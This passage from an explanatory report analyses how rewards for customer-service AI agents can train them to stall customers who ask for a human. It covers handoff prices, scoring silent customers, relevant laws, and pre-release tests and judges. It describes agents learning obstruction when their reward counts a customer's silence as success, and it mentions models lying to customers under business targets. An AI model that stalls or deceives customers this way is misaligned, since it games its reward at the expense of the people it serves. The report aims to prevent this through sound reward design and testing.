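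Incentives for human staff can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues explain that the workers who supervised Taobao's AI agent earned the same for a standardised chat whether the agent finished it or they took it over. Stepping in meant extra work for no extra pay, which may have contributed to the late handoffs of frustrated customers.

### Would training find the policy?

Even when the condition for stalling holds and obstruction scores best, training can reinforce only behaviour that the agent tries. Stoianov and colleagues used 40 training steps, each with 256 conversations and eight attempts at each conversation, or 81,920 attempts in total. If one conversation in ten had contained a request for a human and the untrained model had stalled on 1% of those requests, the training would have included about 80 stalling replies. If the model had stalled on one request in 10,000, there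 would probably have been at most one such reply, leaving almost nothing to reinforce.

How often an agent stalls before training depends on the model and its instructions. The airline agent in *XYEval* gave in as soon as the customer mentioned a supervisor, and a model with that habit would seldom stall. Instructions can make stalling more common. In KnownLieBench, a private business objective was enough to make some models lie in half of their conversations. A company that writes a cost target into the agent's instructions encourages it to stall, and training the agent with a reward that counts the customer's silence as success then reinforces the stalling.

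Even when stalling replies occur, the usual training method may not reinforce them. Suppose that seven of eight attempts comply, each for the same reward, and one stalls. The stalling attempt scores $9 more than the others if the customer leaves and $2 less if the customer stays. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the gain and the loss equal in size, as in the earlier handoff example. Training therefore encourages stalling only if more than half of customers give up, instead of more than 18%. This distortion protects the customer here, but versions of GRPO that skip the division don't provide that protection.

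Simulated customers may also be too persistent. If they always continue until they reach a human or a solution, nobody gives up during training and stalling earns nothing. An agent trained this way can't learn obstruction there, but it may have learned it elsewhere. For example, a company might train its agent to imitate transcripts from a call centre whose first-level workers had orders not to offer refunds, and the agent would copy their stalling. Choosing between versions of an agent by containment rate can also favour obstruction, as can choosing by resolution rate.

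#### When customers come back

When a customer returns, the company can notice that it was wrong to count their silence as success. In the earlier breakdown of the provider's failure cost, half of the customers with an unsolved problem contact the company again. If the company linked each of these contacts to the original conversation and rescored it, *s* would be 50%, just above the 48% needed at the $11.40 price and well above the 30% needed at $6.

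A company that checks too early misses some of the customers who come back. In the live test of the referral agent, repeat contact rose from 28.9% within 48 hours to 39.8% within five days, and the agent's advantage over the old bot shrank from 5.2 percentage points to 2.9. Not all of these contacts meant that a problem was unsolved, but the results depend heavily on how long the company waits before checking. If the provider's returning customers came back on the same schedule as the agent's, all within five days, a 48-hour check would catch about 73% of them and *s* would be 36%.

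At a $6 price, catching 36% of the customers who give up is still enough to make stalling unprofitable. At $11.40, stalling pays if more than 36% of customers give up, compared with 12% when the company catches nobody. An imperfect check can therefore greatly reduce the incentive to stall, because it raises the share of customers an agent would have to drive away for stalling to pay.

The check is least reliable for the customers whom stalling harms most. The company may miss those who phone or go to their bank, and it never hears from those who decide that $42 isn't worth another evening. If the agent can predict who these customers are, for instance because people with small claims rarely come back, the average value of *s* makes the check look more reliable than it is for them. At a $6 price, the provider might catch 50% of give-ups overall but only 10% among customers with small claims.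 Stalling those customers would still be profitable if at least 25% of them gave up.

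## Designing and testing a reward that leaves the way to a human open

An agent learns to stall customers when its reward gives credit for customers who leave, or when the handoff price is far above what a handoff costs. Priya's provider can guard against both problems with a five-step procedure. The figures in the procedure are still invented.

### The procedure

#### Step 1: treat a customer's request as a rule

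The $6 price should apply only when the agent hands over on its own judgement. When a customer asks for a person, software outside the language model should make the transfer. The agent then has nothing to decide, so even a very high price can't train it to refuse. Microsoft's 2019 support bot followed a similar rule.

The software needs a detector, such as a small classifier, that checks each message for a request for a human. If it wrongly detects one in a dispute the agent would solve 85% of the time, the provider spends $9 on a case that would have cost $4.50. If it misses a real request, a quarter of those customers might leave and the rest ask again a turn later, which costs about $5.60 on average. The software should therefore transfer the customer when the detector's result is uncertain, or ask the customer once.

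A confirming question is safe only if a plain "yes" triggers the transfer. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes how Amy Pollick contacted PayPal after hackers emptied her account of $125. The automated assistant offered to connect her to a human, and she typed "Yes". It repeated the offer word for word, four times in all, and never connected her, possibly because of a simple software fault.

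Training must also score conversations that end with the customer asking for a human. Suppose the reward credits the human's resolution and subtracts nothing for the handoff, because the customer asked for it. These conversations then earn 0.90 on average, while handoffs the agent chooses earn 0.70. The agent can gain 0.20 by prompting customers to ask, for example by ending every reply with a reminder that a person is available. If these conversations earn zero, the agent gains by talking customers out of asking.

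When training compares several attempts at the same conversation, developers can avoid both problems by giving the average score of the other attempts to any attempt in which the customer asks for a person. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages the replies that led to the request. But the agent also learns nothing from replies so irritating that customers demand a person, so the provider has to track the request rate separately.

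#### Step 2: score give-ups as failures

The provider should score a conversation as failed if the customer returns with the same problem within a week, through any channel, or disputes the payment with a bank. This step is still needed alongside the request rule, because an agent can tire customers out before they think of asking for a human. Someone has to link those phone calls, emails and disputes to the original chat, and every score is delayed by a week.

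Follow-up contact misses the people who leave for good, so the provider should also phone a random sample of customers who went silent. At 50 cents a minute, 400 completed six-minute calls would cost $1,200 and measure the share of solved problems to within about five percentage points. The provider can then score each silent ending by that share. If 60% of silent customers had their problem solved, the agent earns 0.6 for a silent ending instead of 1.

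The share of silent customers counted as satisfied has to come from similar conversations. Suppose 80% of all silent customers are satisfied, but only 30% of those who, like Priya, had objected to the agent's last explanation. If the reward uses one average for everyone, the agent gets 0.8 when Priya goes silent, compared with 0.70 for a handoff, and stalling has the higher expected reward once 40% of customers like her leave. Averaging the two groups separately lowers the reward for her silence to 0.3, so stalling never has a higher expected reward than a handoff.

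Many people won't answer the phone. If half do, and 60% of those report a solved problem, the true share of solved problems could be between 30% and 80%. Treating most silent customers' problems as unsolved gives the agent less reason to stall, but it also leads the agent to hand over cases it would have solved, because some customers leave without saying their problem was solved.

#### Step 3: credit the agent with the human's resolution

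A handoff should earn the human's outcome minus the price, because an agent that gets no credit for handoffs learns to guess. The provider has to use the same follow-up contact and surveys to judge the workers' cases and the agent's. On Taobao, 43% of customers came back within seven days. If the provider had a similar rate and counted every return as a failure for its workers but not for its agent, *q* would fall to 0.57 and the cutoff to 0.37. The agent would then hand over nobody in the original mix of cases, where *p* is never below 0.4.

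The reward can also subtract less for a well-prepared handoff, such as $4.50 instead of $6 if the agent passes on a summary that saves Priya from repeating herself. The trade article *Is Your AI Escalation Strategy Breaking Customer Trust?* (Cole, 2026) recommends tracking the share of transfers in which the worker receives the transcript, the customer's aim and a list of what the agent has tried. A worker can receive a transcript without reading it, so it is safer to have reviewers count the questions that customers answer twice.

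This step makes the score noisier, because whether the worker succeeds depends on who is on shift and partly on luck. Using the average success rate for each type of problem reduces the noise.

#### Step 4: cap any price that adjusts itself

If a controller raises the handoff price until handoffs fall to a target, the price needs a ceiling close to the measured cost of a handoff. For example, reaching 80% containment in the original mix would take a price of $11.40. With a ceiling of $7.50, the controller stops short of the target, with a cutoff of 0.65 and 58% containment. Overpricing handoffs then wastes about 6 cents per conversation, compared with 81 cents at $11.40.

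The provider misses its target and has to staff 417 handoffs per 1,000 conversations instead of 200, which takes about 22 more hours of work. But its managers now see the shortfall and can hire people, improve the agent or lower the target. If the ceiling rises and falls with the queue, because a handoff costs more at the evening peak, it should still stay well below $27, where stalling can raise the agent's reward even with accurate scoring.

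#### Step 5: recompute the price when staffing, cases or the model change

Staffing changes what a handoff costs, and an upgrade or a new mix of cases changes which problems reach the workers. Suppose the provider's agent learns to solve most routine disputes. The ones it still hands over are harder, so workers need nine minutes instead of six and resolve 80% instead of 90%. The handoff cost rises to $7.50 and the cutoff falls to 0.55. An agent that still uses 0.70 hands over too many disputes and wastes up to $4.50 on each one that falls between the two cutoffs.

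If the provider applies the price through a threshold outside the model, it only has to change a number, but if it trained the price into the agent, it has to retrain the agent. Either way, it needs a new estimate of *q*, which requires another round of randomised handoffs near the cutoff.

### What the law requires

In some places, honouring a request for a human is a legal duty or will become one within weeks. The table shows the legal position as of 5 December 2026.

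| Rule | Status | Whom it covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Applies since 19 June 2026, through national laws | Sellers of financial services at a distance | None in the article on human intervention |
| Spain's Ley 10/2025 | In force, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt | Basic services and larger companies | Under three minutes for 95% of requests, "on average" |
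| California's AB 1609 | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment |
| US "one button" rule for financial companies | Announced in August 2024, never proposed | Nobody | None |

Spain's *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025) is the strictest law. It forbids companies to use automated answering as their only channel. Customers can ask for a person at any point in the conversation and, if unhappy with that person, for a supervisor during the same call. The company may not cut them off because the wait is long. The three-minute rule combines a percentage with an average, so it is unclear how far short waits in the morning can offset long ones in the evening.

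The law covers suppliers of basic services such as energy and transport, as well as companies with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in sales or more than €43 million in assets. Phone and internet companies follow their own sector's rules first, so the law would only fill gaps for a Spanish version of Priya's provider. The preamble mentions six months to adapt, but the operative clause gives companies twelve. Monlex's (2026) business briefing calculates the same December deadline.

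Some of the law's other provisions affect how a company can score give-ups. A company may not close a case merely because its own deadline for resolving it has passed, and it may not survey customers about their satisfaction before the case is resolved. But if a customer files an incomplete complaint and doesn't complete it in the time allowed (at least ten working days), the complaint legally counts as resolved. A company that used this legal definition in its reward would reward its agent for some give-ups. Companies also have to measure the quality of their service, normally every year, hire an accredited auditor to check that the measurements are within 5% of the true values, and publish the audit.

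The EU directive is narrower. The text from the Council of the EU (2023) gives consumers the right "to request and to obtain human intervention" when a financial-services company uses online tools. The right applies before they sign a contract, and "in justified cases" afterwards. The European Parliament's summary gives robo-advice and chatbots as examples of such tools. The dates come from EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, as Ireland has done, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced*. The directive doesn't help a customer with a disputed internet bill. As of June 2025, EU consumers had no right to a human that applied across all sectors, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025).

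Another article of the directive requires member states to act against at least one of three manipulative designs, one of which is repeatedly asking consumers to make a choice they have already made. An agent that keeps asking "Are you sure you want a person?" would be doing something similar, though the article concerns the sale of financial contracts.

According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), only public prosecutors can enforce California's law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law exempts companies that provide services under certain public-utilities laws and comply with them, which may include some phone and internet providers. The appointment that can replace the 15 minutes must be within one business day, according to an Ars Technica report that Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026)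 quotes.

A business coalition led by the state chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), objected that an earlier draft covered free services, reached customers wherever they were, and allowed no more than five minutes on hold at a time and ten in total. The enacted version applies only to paid services and to customers with a California account address. A later draft, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, allowed 15 minutes on hold at a time and an hour in total. The digest of the final law mentions only a good-faith effort to limit hold times.

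*California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handoffs into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a human finishes. This saves the buyer a fee, but a vendor that earns money only when its AI finishes the conversation still has the motive, described earlier, to avoid handoffs.

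In August 2024, the White House announced that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would write a rule letting customers reach a human by pressing a single button. Elliott reports that the bureau never published a proposal. Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, gives people human review of consequential automated decisions in areas such as credit, housing and employment. It would not have helped Pollick, because a hacked account is not such a decision.

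### Would free requests swamp the staff?

Customers asked for an operator in 11.7% of conversations in the live test of the referral-programme agent, and a quarter of VoiceDialer's callers pressed a key for one. Both rates are well below what the usual objection predicts, which is that everyone will ask for a human if asking always works.

When the handoff is priced correctly, the agent hands over 500 of every 1,000 conversations in the provider's original mix. If the customers who ask for a human have problems of ordinary difficulty, the agent would have handed over half of them anyway. Handing over the other half costs an average of $4.50 more per conversation than letting the agent finish.

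| Customers who ask | Extra handoffs per 1,000 conversations | Extra work | Extra cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7% | 59 | 6 hours | $0.26 |
| 15% | 75 | 7.5 hours | $0.34 |
| 25% | 125 | 12.5 hours | $0.56 |
| 50% | 250 | 25 hours | $1.13 |
| 100% | 500 | 50 hours | $2.25 |

If 15% of customers ask for a human, the rule requires about one more worker on an eight-hour shift for every 1,000 conversations. It costs less than an 80% containment target, which wastes 81 cents per conversation, as long as fewer than 36% of customers ask. The table overstates the extra cost if customers who ask have harder problems, because the agent would have handed over more of them anyway. It also assumes that the agent could have kept the other customers who ask at no loss, but some leave when their request is refused.

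The share of customers who ask for a human may rise as people learn that asking works. In the Gartner survey, 87% of customers called access to a human essential when a company uses generative AI for service, though not all of them would necessarily ask for one. The survey also found that 49% would have used a chatbot if the company had offered one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with customer service. A dependable way to reach a human might bring some of the others to the chat. If 15% ask for a human, a customer who starts in the chat costs the provider about $7.09 on average, compared with $9 for one who goes straight to a worker. The savings on about 180 customers who switch to the chat would cover the cost of the extra handoffs among 1,000 existing customers.

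#### Telling customers about the line

The evening peak is the harder problem. Priya would wait 16 minutes, a minute over California's limit, and her handoff would cost $18.50, mostly because it delays the people behind her. A ninth worker would cut the wait to about 14 minutes.

The provider can show customers the expected wait and let them book a call instead. An analysis of one draft for the California Legislature lists both the estimate and a choice between connecting as soon as possible and making an appointment. The estimate alone isn't enough, because Priya would consider her own 16 minutes but not the $10 of delay she causes others. An appointment on a quiet morning reduces the cost of her handoff to about $4.50, plus whatever it costs her to wait overnight for her $42. Customers who are locked out of an account should be able to stay in line.

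#### One honest offer

Before the transfer goes through, the agent can offer once to solve the problem itself, if it would probably succeed. The provider should put the customer in line first and make the offer while they wait, so that refusing doesn't delay the transfer. If 15% of customers ask for a human, the agent would make the offer in 75 of every 1,000 conversations, the ones where it could probably solve the case. If a third of those customers accept, the provider saves $112 on handoffs and spends $37 on making the offers, a net gain of $75. This offsets less than a quarter of the rule's cost, so a second offer to customers who have already refused would be hard to justify.

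### Tests before release

#### Simulated customers who ask for a person

The first test is whether the agent and its software honour requests for a human. The developers write simulated customers, some of whom type only "agent", while others write "is anyone actually there?", "get me your supervisor", or "if you can't fix this, I want somebody who can". The requests should cover every language the company serves, include spelling mistakes, and come both at the start of the chat and in the middle of a refund. The set also needs customers who mention a person without asking for one, such as "the man in your shop told me to write here", so that the developers can count false alarms.

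The developers then record the share of requests honoured and the number of agent replies between the first request and the transfer. They need both figures, because an agent that always transfers after four stalling replies still honours 100% of requests. The number of replies should be zero, or one if the agent makes an offer. If the system honours every request in a set of 300, the developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of requests like those. This result applies only to the set as a whole, so the developers need another 300 requests in Spanish to make the same claim about Spanish speakers.

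Some simulated customers should leave after one or two unhelpful replies. If they all persist until they reach a person, the test can't show whether customers would give up. The test should also give the agent the instructions it will have in live service, including any cost target, because business goals in a prompt made some models lie to customers in the experiments described earlier.

#### A sweep of the price

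Next, the developers run the agent at several handoff prices and plot how often it hands over. With the original mix and 15% of customers asking, the theory predicts these results:

| Handoff price | Cutoff | Handoffs among customers who don't ask | All handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.90 | 83% | 86% |
| $3 | 0.80 | 67% | 72% |
| $6 | 0.70 | 50% | 58% |
| $9 | 0.60 | 33% | 43% |
| $12 | 0.50 | 17% | 29% |
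| $15 | 0.40 | 0% | 15% |

The last column should never fall below 15%, whatever the price. If it does, the agent is refusing requests or discouraging people from making them. The share of requests honoured should also stay the same at every price.

The rest of the curve can reveal other faults. If the handoff rate hardly changes with the price, training may have introduced its own cutoff, as dividing by the standard deviation does. A rate close to 100% at moderate prices suggests that the agent has learned to hand over everything. A sudden drop between two neighbouring prices means that the agent gives nearly the same estimate of *p* to many different cases. Each row of the table requires a separate training run when the price is built into the agent, so a company might test only three prices. One set of conversations is enough for the whole table if the price is instead a threshold outside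 the model.

#### A group that goes straight to humans

Simulations can't show how real customers react, so the company should start with a small live trial. It sends a random group of customers directly to human workers and gives the others the agent. After a week or more, it compares repeat contact, disputed payments, cancellations and survey answers for everyone in each group, including those who went silent. This trial measures whether the service as a whole leaves more people with unsolved problems than sending them directly to workers would, while the earlier randomised test near the cutoff measures how much a human adds to borderline cases.

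Even a correctly priced agent leaves more problems unsolved than workers would, 12.5% compared with 10% in the original mix. With an 80% containment target, the agent leaves 21.2% unsolved. About 700 customers in each group are usually enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15%, if the provider learns how every case ended. Sending 700 customers straight to workers costs about $1,600 more than giving them the agent. With groups this small, a gap of a few points can't be told apart from chance, so a company that wants to detect a slight rise in give-ups needs a longer trial.

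### Deciding whether a reply reaches a person

All these counts depend on recognising a real handoff. The test in *SCOPE*, described at the start, counts a ticket for a human specialist, for example, but not a phone number or a general support page. In the paper's example program, a small language model judges from the whole conversation whether the policy called for a handoff. It separately judges, from the agent's last reply alone, whether that reply connects the customer to a person. Ordinary code then compares the two answers.

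Programs of this kind were more accurate than a single prompt with both weaker and stronger models. On 286 test conversations, GPT-5.4 nano gave the right verdict 56% of the time with the whole policy in one prompt and 82% with such a program. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 69% to 95%. Even at 95%, a judge would make about 15 errors in 300 conversations, too many to confirm that an agent misses fewer than 1% of requests. People should therefore read every conversation that the judge marks as a missed request, along with a sample of the rest. These figures cover both questions together, so accuracy may be higher on the question about the last reply alone.

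In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a refund for a blender that never arrived. The agent replies that it has logged the report and asks for three to five business days while "we" check with the carrier. The paper labels this as no handoff. The reply sounds much like a ticket, which would count, but it doesn't mention a human specialist. A company should settle such borderline cases in writing before it trains an agent, because the agent would get credit for a handoff whenever its reply satisfied the judge, even if no person was involved.

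A judge that reads only text can't tell when a promised transfer never happens. It would correctly reject PayPal's repeated offers, since asking the customer a question isn't a handoff, but it would accept "I'm connecting you now" from an agent whose transfer tool had failed. The provider should check the text against its own records, which show whether the tool ran, whether the customer joined the line and whether a worker answered.

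### What service benchmarks score

A company still needs these tests even if its agent scores well on a standard benchmark. τ-bench grades mainly the final state of the company's database. If a task requires a refund and the agent transfers the customer instead, it fails, even if the customer asked for a person. If a task requires no change, an agent that transfers the customer, one that correctly declines and one that stalls until the customer leaves can all finish with the same database and pass. An agent trained with this grading as its reward would get no credit for handing over a case it was supposed to solve. Before relying on any later version in the τ-bench family, a company should check whether some tasks require a transfer.

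*SCOPE*'s escalation data come closer, because they count both kinds of error. The agent failed to hand over when it should have in 69 of the test conversations, and handed over without cause in 70. But the policy calls for a handoff only after the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times, so an agent that transferred Priya the first time she asked for a person would be marked wrong. To use the data, the provider would have to relabel each conversation by its own rule, under which one request is enough, and add many more conversations in which a customer asks outright for a person.
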